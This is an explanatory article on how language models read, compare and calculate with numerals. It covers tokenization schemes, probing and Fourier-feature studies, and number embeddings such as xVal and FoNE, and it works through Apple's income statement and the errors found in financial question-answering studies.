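# Numeracy in language models: reading, calculating with and checking the numbers in financial tables

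## What a language model must do to handle numbers

Numeracy in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is the ability to read, compare and calculate with the numbers in a text correctly. This matters most when people act on the answers. Financial professionals increasingly ask these programs numerical questions about company accounts, and Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) warn in *VeriFin* that a wrong answer can be hard to detect or trace once it has entered a spreadsheet, a valuation model or a risk report.

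### From text to an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model receives it, so "34,550" may arrive as the three tokens "34", "," and "550". Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the step. A number is a value, and a numeral is a way of writing it. "34,550" and "3.455 × 10^4" are different numerals for the same number, but their tokens don't make that obvious.

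The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that training has adjusted so that tokens with similar surroundings have similar vectors. A stack of layers then updates each vector using the vectors of the other tokens in the text. The vector at any layer is called the token's hidden state. Through these updates, the hidden state of the token "550" can encode that it is the end of a research budget figure for 2025, in millions of dollars. The model learns whatever arithmetic it can do during training, since nobody builds an adding circuit into the layers.

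If a model answers 34,550 + 27,601 directly, it has to write the leading "62" of 62,151 before the lower digits, even though the "2" depends on a carry from them. Most recent models can write reasoning tokens before answering, in which they add 550 and 601, write down the carry and then add the thousands. With code execution, instead of adding, the model writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the result comes back into the text as new tokens. The computer will add correctly, but the model may have given it the wrong numbers.

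### Apple's income statement

Companies listed in the United States must publish an annual report, the Form 10-K, and a shorter quarterly one, the 10-Q. They label the figures in these filings with XBRL tags, which are machine-readable and give each figure's concept, period and unit. Each filing includes an income statement, which starts with the company's sales and subtracts costs to reach its profit. The one below is Apple's, in millions of dollars. Its rows and labels follow a compact version that Hall and colleagues print as a sample question for VeriFin, their system for checking numerical answers against filings.

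| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 383,285 | 391,035 | 416,161 |
| Cost of goods sold | 214,137 | 210,352 | 220,960 |
| Gross profit | 169,148 | 180,683 | 195,201 |
| Research and development | 29,915 | 31,370 | 34,550 |
| Selling, general and administrative | 24,932 | 26,097 | 27,601 |
| Total operating expenses | 54,847 | 57,467 | 62,151 |
| Operating income | 114,301 | 123,216 | 133,050 |
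| Nonoperating income (expense) | (565) | 269 | (321) |
| Income before taxes | 113,736 | 123,485 | 132,729 |
| Income tax expense | 16,741 | 29,749 | 20,719 |
| Net income | 96,995 | 93,736 | 112,010 |

Hall and colleagues blank out the 62,151 and ask a model to work it out. In the table above, that figure and the parentheses on the nonoperating line come from Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025). Accountants use parentheses to mark negative numbers.

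### Five abilities behind one answer

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) divides basic numeracy into mapping a numeral to the right value and carrying out arithmetic correctly. To answer a question about a filing, a model must also find the right figures, choose a formula, and judge whether the result is plausible. People easily confuse these abilities because a failure in any of them produces a wrong number.

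A model must first read the numbers correctly, including their signs. The table that Hall and colleagues print gives the nonoperating line for 2025 as 321, without the parentheses Apple uses to mark it as negative. A model that took this at face value would add 321 to operating income and get 133,371 before taxes. Apple's figure is 132,729, so the error would be $642 million, twice the size of the misread item. A model can also misread scale. The 34,550 in the table means $34.55 billion, so a model that answers "$34,550" has the right digits but is wrong by a factor of a million.

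Finding the right figure is a separate skill from reading it correctly. Asked what Apple spent on research in fiscal 2025, a model that reads one column too far to the left returns 31,370, a correctly read number from the wrong year. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error by a financial agent, a language model that searches documents and calls other software to answer a question. Asked whether Walmart or Tesla had the lower concentration ratio, the agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024.

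A model must also choose the right formula. Operating income rose by 9,834 between 2024 and 2025, from 123,216 to 133,050. Growth is that rise divided by the earlier year's figure, which gives 8.0%. Dividing by the later year's figure gives 7.4%, which is wrong even though the inputs and arithmetic are correct. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that made a similar mistake when it had to say how significant one of Caterpillar's segments was. It divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. The correct base was the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had already retrieved both denominators.

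Adding 34,550 and 27,601 and getting 61,151 would be a pure calculating error. Dropping the carry from 550 + 601 gives that result.

If a model reports Apple's operating expenses as 61,151 instead of 62,151, plausibility alone won't reveal the error. Operating expenses were 57,467 the year before, and the implied growth of about 6% is unremarkable for Apple. Subtracting the wrong figure from gross profit exposes the error, because the result is 134,050 and the table has 133,050. Judging plausibility works better on large errors. If a model slips a decimal place and reports operating expenses of 621,510, that implies Apple spent half as much again as its entire revenue in the most profitable year in the table, which a reader should recognize as wrong. Models can also misjudge the size of a correct number. One agent in the collection that Guan and colleagues studied worked out that 43.3% of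 Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, and called this the majority.

### Why company accounts are a hard test

Apple states three scales in a single heading: dollars in millions, shares in thousands, and per-share amounts unscaled. Earnings per share are net income divided by the number of shares, which the filing lists as 112,010 and 14,948,500 respectively. Dividing the first by the second as written gives $0.0075. The correct figure is $7.49, a thousand times larger, because net income is in millions and the share count is in thousands.

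Reporting periods cause subtler trouble. Apple defines its fiscal year as the 52 or 53 weeks ending on the last Saturday of September (*Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, in the same 10-K), so the quarter that ended on 27 December 2025 belongs to fiscal 2026. Sales in that quarter were $143,756 million, compared with $124,300 million in the same quarter a year earlier (*FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*). Fiscal 2025 sales were $416,161 million, but replacing that year's first quarter with the later one gives $435,617 million for a period very close to calendar 2025. A question about Apple's sales "in 2025" therefore has two defensible answers nearly $20 billion apart. Even neighbouring annual columns can cover periods of different lengths, since by the dates in the filing, fiscal 2023 had 53 weeks and fiscal 2024 had 52.

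Labels also vary between tables. The table above has revenue, cost of goods sold and gross profit, while Apple's own filing has net sales, cost of sales and gross margin. Many analysts use "gross margin" for a percentage, which Apple lists separately as "gross margin percentage" (46.9% in 2025). Several lines also have nearly equal values. Operating income and income before taxes differ by only a quarter of one percent, but they are different concepts, and a valuation that needs one cannot use the other. VeriFin's tolerance is small enough to separate the two, since for a figure in whole millions it accepts an answer only if it is within half a million dollars of the correct one.

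### The first tests, in 2019

Researchers first studied reading, the most basic of these abilities, before today's chatbots existed. The standard tool then was the word embedding, a single fixed vector for each word or numeral, which a program learned from the words that appeared near it in large collections of text. Two groups asked whether these vectors contained any information about the size of a number.

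In *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019) tested whether the distances between number vectors reflect the sizes of the numbers. For example, the vector for 3 should be nearer to the vector for 4 than to that for a more distant number. When the more distant number was as far away as possible, such as 1,000,000, the pretrained embeddings passed between 82% and 96% of the tests. When it was 5, they passed between 52% and 63%, where chance is 50%. When 4 had to be the nearest of all the numbers in the vocabulary, the best embedding passed 18%. The embeddings did even worse on tests of whether "3" was close to "three", mostly scoring no better than chance.

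The group guessed that the rough sense of size came from the surrounding text. Percent signs and the names of months tend to follow small numbers, while words like "census" and "election" tend to follow larger ones, so context alone separates small numbers from large ones. That would explain why 3 and 1,000,000 end up far apart and 4 and 5 do not.

A few months later, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by a different method. They started with a reading-comprehension program that was surprisingly good at comparing quantities, scoring 89 out of 100 on either-or comparison questions but 49 on the full set. To find out where this skill came from, they trained probes, which are small models that predict a piece of information from an embedding. One probe had to pick the largest of five numbers of similar size, another had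 to output a number's value, and a third had to add two numbers. They trained each probe on 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the remaining 20%.

The probe on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, picked the largest of five integers 90% of the time for integers below 100 and 72% for integers up to 9,999, where guessing gives 20%. Over the same ranges, accuracy fell from 95% to 52% for BERT, an early language model that splits numerals into pieces. The group suspected that the splitting caused the drop, since two numbers close in value can break into quite different pieces. The typical error in recovering a value from GloVe also grew, from about 2 for numbers below 100 to 174 for numbers up to 9,999. Most of this ability collapsed outside the training range. A GloVe probe trained on 0 to 150 did no better than chance on 151 to 160.

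Wallace and colleagues concluded that ordinary embeddings contain a surprising degree of numeracy, while Naik and colleagues concluded that embeddings are inadequate for handling numbers precisely. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a trained probe can extract information that the distance between vectors misses. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that a program uses it. Both groups found that the vectors captured size only roughly, and the probes lost precision as the numbers grew. None of the probes' integer ranges reached as high as Apple's 34,550. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) describes two directions of later research, designing special embeddings for numbers and testing the newer models that turn a whole passage into one vector.

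### Proofs of famous conjectures, wrong figures from accounts

By late 2026 the abilities of language models looked uneven. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) independently reran the checks, and all of them finished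 without error.

Yet in August of the same year, Hall and colleagues had asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 67 numerical questions about company filings on a low reasoning setting, and it got at least 12 wrong.

Much of the answer is that the tasks use different abilities. A proof in Lean needs no figures from a document, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow. The meaning of the question was also settled in advance, because experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) uses two separate tools to compare that statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proves. Nobody makes such checks for a question about Apple's "2025" sales. A program that divides by the wrong year's revenue still returns a number, and nothing in the run marks it as wrong.

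The errors that Guan and colleagues collected fit this account. They took 190 wrong answers by financial agents and sorted them by the earliest cause of the mistake. In 145 cases (76.3%), the agent had missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. In 32 (16.8%), it used the wrong definition, method or formula, or misread what the result meant. Arithmetic and sign errors accounted for 2. The shares are approximate because a language model sorted the answers in a single pass and nobody checked its labels. Sorting by earliest cause also hides any arithmetic slip that came after a wrong figure. Still, a great many cases would have to be mislabelled for arithmetic and sign errors to be the main problem.

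## How numerals are read, and what the model knows about their value

A tokenizer splits numerals into tokens before a model processes them. Tokenizers differ in where they split, and some splits make a number's value harder for the model to recover.

### How tokenizers cut a numeral

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large body of text into one token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) applied BPE to numerals without any special rule, so a common numeral such as the year 1945 could be one token while rarer ones were split into several. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* traces the rules that later designers imposed. Meta's Llama and Llama 2 split every numeral into single digits, while Llama 3 groups digits in threes, starting from the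 left. A tokenizer can also group from the right, the way people place commas.

Apple's research budget for 2025 is written 34550 without its comma. Grouping the digits from the left gives 345|50, grouping them from the right gives 34|550, and splitting the number into single digits gives 3|4|5|5|0.

When 34550 is split from the left into 345|50, the token "345" stands for 34,500. The same token stands for 3,450 in 3450 and for 345,000 in 345500, so its value depends on how many digits follow it. With grouping from the right, the last token always counts units and the one before it always counts thousands, so "550" means 550 in both 34550 and 1034550. If each digit is its own token, the model has only ten tokens to learn, but it must count the digits to find that the 3 in 34550 means 30,000. Under any of these schemes, a model processing the first token has no access to the later ones. It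 can only combine the tokens into the full value at the last token, which is where researchers usually look for it.

Where a numeral is split into tokens matters most when two numerals differ in length. Apple's operating income and operating expenses for 2025 add up to its gross profit, 133050 + 62151 = 195201. Grouping the digits in threes from the right gives 133|050 + 62|151 = 195|201, which separates into 050 + 151 = 201 and 133 + 62 = 195. Grouping from the left gives 133|050 + 621|51 = 195|201. The token "621" mixes 62 thousands with 1 hundred, and the model has to separate them before it can add 62 to 133.

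Apple prints the figure as 34,550, and the comma makes Llama 3's tokenizer split the digits into 34 and 550, as it would if it grouped them in threes from the right. A script that strips the commas from a table before sending it to such a model removes this benefit.

Hugging Face trained models that differed only in their tokenizer. Each had about 1.45 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) and was trained on the same mixture of roughly 120 billion tokens. The table gives the share of simple arithmetic problems each model answered correctly after seeing five worked examples.

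| Tokenizer | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BPE | 72% | 37% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Groups of three from the left | 72% | 43% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Groups of three from the right | 75% | 46% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Single digits | 76% | 44% | 26% | 18% | 14% |

Models that read numbers one digit at a time do clearly better once the numbers have three or more digits. But these were small models, and even the best of them failed on most five-digit problems. The gap between tokenizers narrowed on word problems.

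A better way of splitting numerals can also help a model that has already been trained. When Hugging Face grouped digits from the right for the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3, without retraining it, the model's average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%. Its accuracy on subtraction, multiplication and division did not change significantly.

### Why some models rank 9.11 above 9.9

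Around 2024, many otherwise strong chatbots became known for saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The usual explanation is tokenization. Both numerals begin with the tokens "9" and ".", but the last token is "11" in 9.11 and "9" in 9.9. Ni argues that the model compares these last tokens as if they were whole numbers, and 11 is more than 9.

The same error can arise with figures from Apple's accounts. Selling, general and administrative costs were 6.7% of revenue in 2024, rounded to one decimal place, and 6.63% in 2025, rounded to two. A model that treats the decimals as whole numbers and compares 63 with 7 will report that the share rose, when it fell.

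A rival explanation is that the model reads the numerals as something other than decimals. Software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, 11 September comes after 9 September, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9. Such numerals are common in training text. The blog post *LLM arithmetic* (2025) explains the related failure on 3.9 − 3.11 this way, and predicts that marking the numerals as mathematics should fix it. When the blogger wrote the problem in TeX, a typesetting language for formulas, every model tried got it right, including small ones that had failed on the plain version. The post gives no counts, so this evidence is anecdotal, but the test is easy to repeat.

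Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, provides better evidence that the surrounding text matters. He asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger in three formats. The model was wrong every time with "Q:" and "A:" labels, wrong at least 95% of the time in its standard chat format, and always right in a plain format ending in "Answer:". He ran each format 1,000 times, but the model was set to pick its likeliest token at every step, so the repeats add little to a single run. The results differed between formats even though the numerals and tokenizer were the same, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

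Sandoval also tried four other pairs in the question-and-answer format. The model got 10.9 against 10.11 wrong but 8.7 against 8.12, 7.9 against 7.85 and 3.4 against 3.25 right, even though in all four pairs the smaller decimal has the larger whole number after the point. The date account doesn't predict this pattern either, since 8.12 looks as much like a date as 10.11 does. Five pairs on one model are too few to settle the question.

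A model can still misjudge which of two decimals is larger when its tokenizer splits numerals into single digits. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces the step-by-step reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as it compares 9.11 with 9.8. Qwen's tokenizer splits numerals digit by digit, so the model never receives "11" as one token. It still wrote that 11 is greater than 8 and therefore .11 is greater than .8. Children make the same mistake when they have learned whole numbers but not yet place value after the decimal point. Writing out the steps did not correct the error. This is only one example, but it is hard to reconcile with tokenization as the sole cause.

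Whether current models still make the error is uncertain. In December 2025 *LLM arithmetic* still described models failing on 3.9 − 3.11 in plain text. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on comparing decimals and found that Claude stayed accurate up to much longer numerals than the other two, so long decimals still caused errors in leading models of early 2026. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of the 9.11 question on the models of late 2026, and one right answer in a chat is weak evidence because the format mattered so much in Sandoval's runs.

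### What the hidden states contain and what the model answers

Using probes, Wallace and colleagues (2019) found rough information about the size of numbers in word vectors. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) looked for the same information in modern models and checked whether the models' answers used it.

Their test questions compare two numbers written in different notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" They generated 11,200 such pairs, 1,400 for each length from two to nine digits, and kept 1,600 for the final test. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered after seeing one solved example, as did GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI offers as models that answer without long reasoning.

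The group also trained two kinds of probe on the open models. One used the hidden state of a number's last token to predict the number's base-2 logarithm, which rises by one each time the number doubles. The other used the hidden state of the question's last token to classify which of the two numbers was larger.

| Model | Its own answer | Probe | Answer after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with probe loss |
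|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the small models' answers ranged from no better than chance to poor, while the probes picked the larger number more than 93% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 mini 92.1%. Their weights are not public, so only OpenAI could probe them.

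The gap is real, but part of it arises because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the model saw a single example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, which was the position of the right answer in that example. Swapping the two numbers in the example made Llama-2 name the first one instead. A model that copies a position isn't comparing the numbers, so its 50% accuracy is weak evidence of how well it grasps their size. All the models improved when given up to five examples. After each model was fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) on the same 8,000 pairs, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%.

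For the results in the last column, the group added a second objective to the fine-tuning by adding 0.02 times the probe's error to the ordinary language-model loss. This pushed the hidden states to separate larger numbers from smaller ones more cleanly. Average accuracy rose by a further 3.2 percentage points. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B reached 99%, while Llama-2's accuracy barely changed and Llama-3.1's fell slightly. Improving the internal representation seems to help, though not in every model.

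The size probe was less exact than the comparison probe. On Mistral-7B its typical error was 2.3% on the synthetic questions and 19% on numerals in scientific papers. A probe trained on one notation also did badly on the other, so the 2.3% depends heavily on the narrow format of the questions. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, ranking them by their predicted sizes was no better than chance. Apple's operating income in 2024 and 2025 (123,216 and 133,050) falls within that range, as would most year-on-year comparisons in a set of accounts. The comparison probe did better on close pairs, which suggests that some models compute the comparison itself as they read the question, rather than just storing two rough sizes. GPT-4.1 still got only 75% to 85% right when the numbers were within about 7% of each other.

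Yuchi and colleagues also report, in a footnote, that models compared numerals in the same notation with 100% accuracy. This seems to conflict with Sandoval's result, particularly as both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labelled questions and answers in the same way. A likely explanation is that a random sample of numerals contains few pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, so an average over thousands of random pairs can hide a pair that models get wrong every time.

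The group acknowledges several limits. They did not trace how a model uses the information that the probes found. The comparison results come from synthetic questions in one fixed wording, with positive exponents only. The probing covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. The experiment also leaves out units, which can reverse a comparison, since 5 miles is more than 50 metres. That omission matters for accounts, where mixed notation usually means a table entry of 34,550 under the heading "in millions" and a mention of $34.6 billion elsewhere in the text. The experiment does not show how well a model matches the two.

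### Numbers as angles

Knowing roughly how large numbers are isn't enough to find the last digit of their sum. Models also hold a second kind of information about numbers, which repeats at regular intervals.

Along some directions, the embeddings of the tokens 0 to 999 rise and fall in waves as the numbers increase. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 847, so it encodes the last digit. A wave with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Researchers find these waves, which they call Fourier features, with a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each. They call a period that stands out a spike. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of pretrained language models, and described how models use the waves to add.

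The model treats a number as an angle. For a period of 10, each step is a tenth of a full turn, or 36°. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the two coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two numbers, it adds their angles.

Apple's operating expenses for 2023 were 29,915 + 24,932. The last digits are 5 and 2, which sit at 180° and 72° on a circle with 36° per digit. The angles add up to 252°, and 252 ÷ 36 = 7, the last digit of the correct total, 54,847. A network that stores only coordinates can't add the angles directly, but it can find the coordinates of their sum by multiplying and adding. The cosine is cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, which here is (−1 × 0.309) − (0 × 0.951) = −0.309. The sine is sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b, which gives −0.951. These are the coordinates of the point at 252°.

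A longer period handles more digits at once. With a period of 1,000, each step is 0.36°, so 915 sits at 329.4° and 932 at 335.52°. They add up to 664.92°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 304.92°, which is 847, the last three digits of the total. That full turn is the carry, which the model has to track separately to get 29 + 24 + 1 = 54 thousands. Because the steps are so small, a slight error in the angle can turn 847 into 846 or 848. Shorter periods separate such neighbours. The period of 2, for example, rules out both 846 and 848, because an odd number plus an even number is odd.

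In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that language models use trigonometry of this kind to do addition. The same year, Levy and Geva concluded that models hold a number as separate base-10 digits rather than as a single value, while Zhu, Dai and Sui found that hidden states encode an integer's value along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hidden states may contain both kinds of information, since they have thousands of dimensions and a probe finds only what it was trained to look for.

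In *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues showed that a spike on its own is weak evidence of a usable code. They found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and in GloVe, the word vectors that Wallace and colleagues probed in 2019. They also found them without any model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in training text.

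To test whether the code was usable, researchers trained probes to recover the remainder when a number is divided by a period T, which is the last digit when T = 10. They scored each probe with Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − 1/T) ÷ (1 − 1/T), which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. The probe on a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, scored 85% at T = 10. An LSTM, an older design, was trained on the same text and had a stronger spike, but its probe did no better than guessing.

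A toy example from the proof shows how this can happen. It places each number on a line at 5 × (its last digit) + B × (the digits before it), so 17 lands at 35 + B. If B is 0.03, every number under 1,000 that ends in 7 falls between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so cutting the line into ten stretches recovers the last digit perfectly. If B is 31, then 7 lands at 35, 12 at 41 and 17 at 66, and numbers with different endings are mixed together along the whole line. The best division into ten stretches then finds the last digit about 11% of the time, barely above guessing. The strength of the wave at period 10 is the same in both cases. A spike at that period shows that numbers with the same ending differ on average from the others, but they can still be too spread out to tell apart.

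Pretrained models mostly pass the stricter test. In eight of them, from GPT-2 upwards, Fu and colleagues recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Remainders after division by 7 stayed at chance in all but DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84%. The preference for 2, 5 and 10 seems to come from the decimal system, since models the group trained on base-15 addition developed usable codes for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

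They also probed numerals that span several tokens. Llama-3-8B splits 34550 into 345|50, so to know that the number ends in 550, the model has to carry over the 5 from "345". A probe on the last token's hidden state in the middle layers recovered the last three digits of numbers up to 999,999 with a kappa of 92%. So the model largely makes up for an awkward split as it reads, at least for numerals of this length.

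To show that the code is useful, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their small models on long addition. The model with a usable code learned faster than the one trained on text whose numbers had been shuffled at random. The shuffling probably damaged more than the code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the code's effect.

### How leading models did on basic number tasks

Ni's August 2026 survey gives the widest recent results on reading numerals, comparing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on the same tests. The main test, Number Cookbook, has 44 combinations of task and notation, covering whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Ni separated the reading tasks (comparing, converting formats, rounding, counting digits) from the calculating tasks (arithmetic and picking out individual digits). Every model setting scored higher on reading than on calculating, by an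 average of about 19 percentage points on numerals of ordinary length and 27 on longer ones.

Claude was the last to fail at comparing decimals and Gemini the last to fail at counting digits, while GPT-5.4 was strong at comparing whole numbers. Ni attributes these differences to the models' tokenizers, which is plausible, but the models also differ in size, training data and other respects. The Hugging Face experiment changed only the tokenizer, so it is better evidence of the tokenizer's effect.

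| Share correct | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number Cookbook, ordinary lengths | 76.6% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Number Cookbook, longer numerals | 40.2% | 50.0% | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Lists of numbers | 98.3% | 33.9% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| School word problems | 96.8% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 78.2% |
| Word problems with an added clause | 94.3% | 85.5% | 10.5% | 56.3% |

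The first two rows are believable because accuracy falls on longer numerals in every column. It falls least for Gemini with more reasoning, which lets a model work through a long numeral step by step. The digit-level scores are consistent with this. GPT-5.4 got 40% of the longer answers exactly right but 65% of the individual digits, which means many of its wrong answers were partly right.

The exact figures in the last three rows are a poor basis for choosing a model. It is hard to believe that Gemini 3 solves only a quarter of school word problems while leading on the number tasks, that Claude does better on word problems when an extra clause makes them harder, or that Claude scores 34% on lists when GPT-5.4 scores 98%. Scores like these often come from a grading script that marks a right answer wrong unless it is in one particular form. The survey is also careless in places. It credits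 Number Cookbook and a second test, NumericBench, to the wrong lead authors, and its reference list still includes a note to verify one of the entries before submission. These problems don't make the first two rows wrong.

### A short test to run on a model

Anyone who plans to use a model on financial accounts can check in an afternoon how well it reads numerals. Each case below uses Apple's figures and tests for a different weakness.

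| Question | Correct answer | Weakness it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which is larger, 6.7% or 6.63%? | 6.7% | Reading decimals as whole numbers |
| Which is larger, 3.455 × 10^4 or 34,601? | 34,601 | Mixed notation, close values |
| Which is larger, 123216 or 133050? | 133050 | Close values without commas |
| Is 34,550 in a table headed "in millions" the same amount as $34.55 billion? | Yes | Scale |
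| Which is larger, (565) or (321)? | (321) | Parentheses as minus signs |
| What are the last three digits of 34550? | 550 | Digits split across tokens |
| How many digits does 34550000000 have? | 11 | Long numerals |
| A German report gives revenue as 34.550 euros. Is that more than 1,000 euros? | Yes | Points that separate thousands |

A good test has ten or twenty variants of each case, with figures from the filings the model will handle, since a famous pair like 9.11 and 9.9 may have appeared in its training text along with the answer. It asks every comparison in both orders, to catch a model that favours one position. It also puts each question in at least two formats, one of them the exact prompt that the finished system will use.

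It is worth keeping the raw replies and reading every one that the script marks wrong, because some will be right answers in an unexpected form. Even if a model makes no mistakes in 100 independent questions, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, and a 10-K contains thousands of figures.

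## Number embeddings: giving the model a number's value directly

A model that receives "34,550" as three tokens has to combine them to get the number. A number embedding removes this step. A program finds each numeral in the text, calculates a vector from its value or digits, and gives the vector to the model in place of the ordinary tokens or alongside them.

Three methods, xVal, FoNE and BitTokens, replace each numeral with one placeholder token and encode the number's value in that token's vector. To write a number, the model predicts the placeholder, and a small extra output layer, the number head, calculates the value. The methods differ in how they turn a value into a vector, and this affects which calculations a network can easily learn.

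### xVal: one vector, scaled by the value

Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023), in *xVal*, train a single vector, u, for the placeholder and multiply it by the number:

embedding of x = x × u

The vector for 2 is twice as long as the vector for 1, and the vector for −2 points in the opposite direction from the vector for 2. The scheme can represent any number, even one that never occurred in training.

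The trouble starts inside the model, because the first layer normalizes each token's vector, rescaling it to a standard length. If the vector contained only x × u, this would erase everything except the sign. The value survives because the model first adds another vector, which encodes the token's position in the text. When u and the position vector both have length 1 and stand at right angles, what remains of x in the direction of u is

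x ÷ √(1 + x²)

This gives 0.447 for 0.5, 0.894 for 2 and 0.981 for 5. Larger numbers all give values just below 1, so Apple's 34,550 and 27,601 are the same to eight decimal places. Golkar and colleagues therefore rescale all numbers to between −5 and 5 before training. But one scale rarely suits a whole set of accounts. If Apple's revenue of 416,161 becomes 5, the research budget becomes 0.415, earnings per share of 7.49 become 0.00009, and a difference of $1 million in any line becomes 0.000012.

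The number head returns a single value, and training reduces the squared difference between that value and the correct one. A small change in the input numbers then causes a small change in the answer, which suits physical measurements. On forecasts of surface temperature, xVal had a mean squared error of 1.75 after 9 hours of training. The best of four text-based encodings had an error of 2.14 after 19 hours, and the other three had errors of 20 or more. In a test on simulated planetary orbits, the correct answers were values left out of training. Most of the text-based encodings returned only values from the training data, while xVal gave answers in between.

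The same smoothness is a weakness for accounts. Golkar and colleagues also tested whether a model could look up a number in a short list and repeat it, and with xVal it came close but could not reproduce the number exactly. Coming close isn't enough for VeriFin, which rejects an answer on Apple's revenue that is off by more than half a million dollars. Training with squared error also moves the head's prediction towards the average when two answers are plausible. Apple's "2025" sales are either $416,161 million or $435,617 million, depending on the period, and the prediction would move towards $425,889 million, which is wrong for both.

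### FoNE: one angle for each digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, kept every digit. Much the same group had found the Fourier features that arise by themselves in pretrained models, and they now wrote such a code by hand. For a number x and a period T, it consists of the pair

cos(360° × x ÷ T), sin(360° × x ÷ T)

FoNE uses one pair for each of the periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and adds the periods 1, 0.1 and smaller for digits after the decimal point. Only the remainder of x after division by T affects the angle. For Apple's research budget of 34,550 the pairs are:

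| Period | Remainder | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 198° | −0.951 | −0.309 |
| 10,000 | 4,550 | 163.8° | −0.960 | 0.279 |
| 100,000 | 34,550 | 124.38° | −0.565 | 0.825 |

These ten values hold the whole number, and zeros can fill the rest of the vector. Each remainder adds one digit to the one above it, so the column begins 0, 50, 550. As in the models' own codes, the shorter periods are needed to tell neighbouring numbers apart, because going from 34,550 to 34,551 turns the angle for period 100,000 by only 0.0036°. Normalization doesn't change the encoded number, because scaling a pair leaves its angle unchanged.

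To write a number, the head reads the final hidden state in pairs of values, one pair for each digit. It compares each pair with ten points on a circle, which stand for the digits 0 to 9 and are spaced 36° apart starting at 0°, and picks the nearest. A pair at 190° is closest to 180°, so the digit is 5. The angle can be off by almost 18° without changing the digit.

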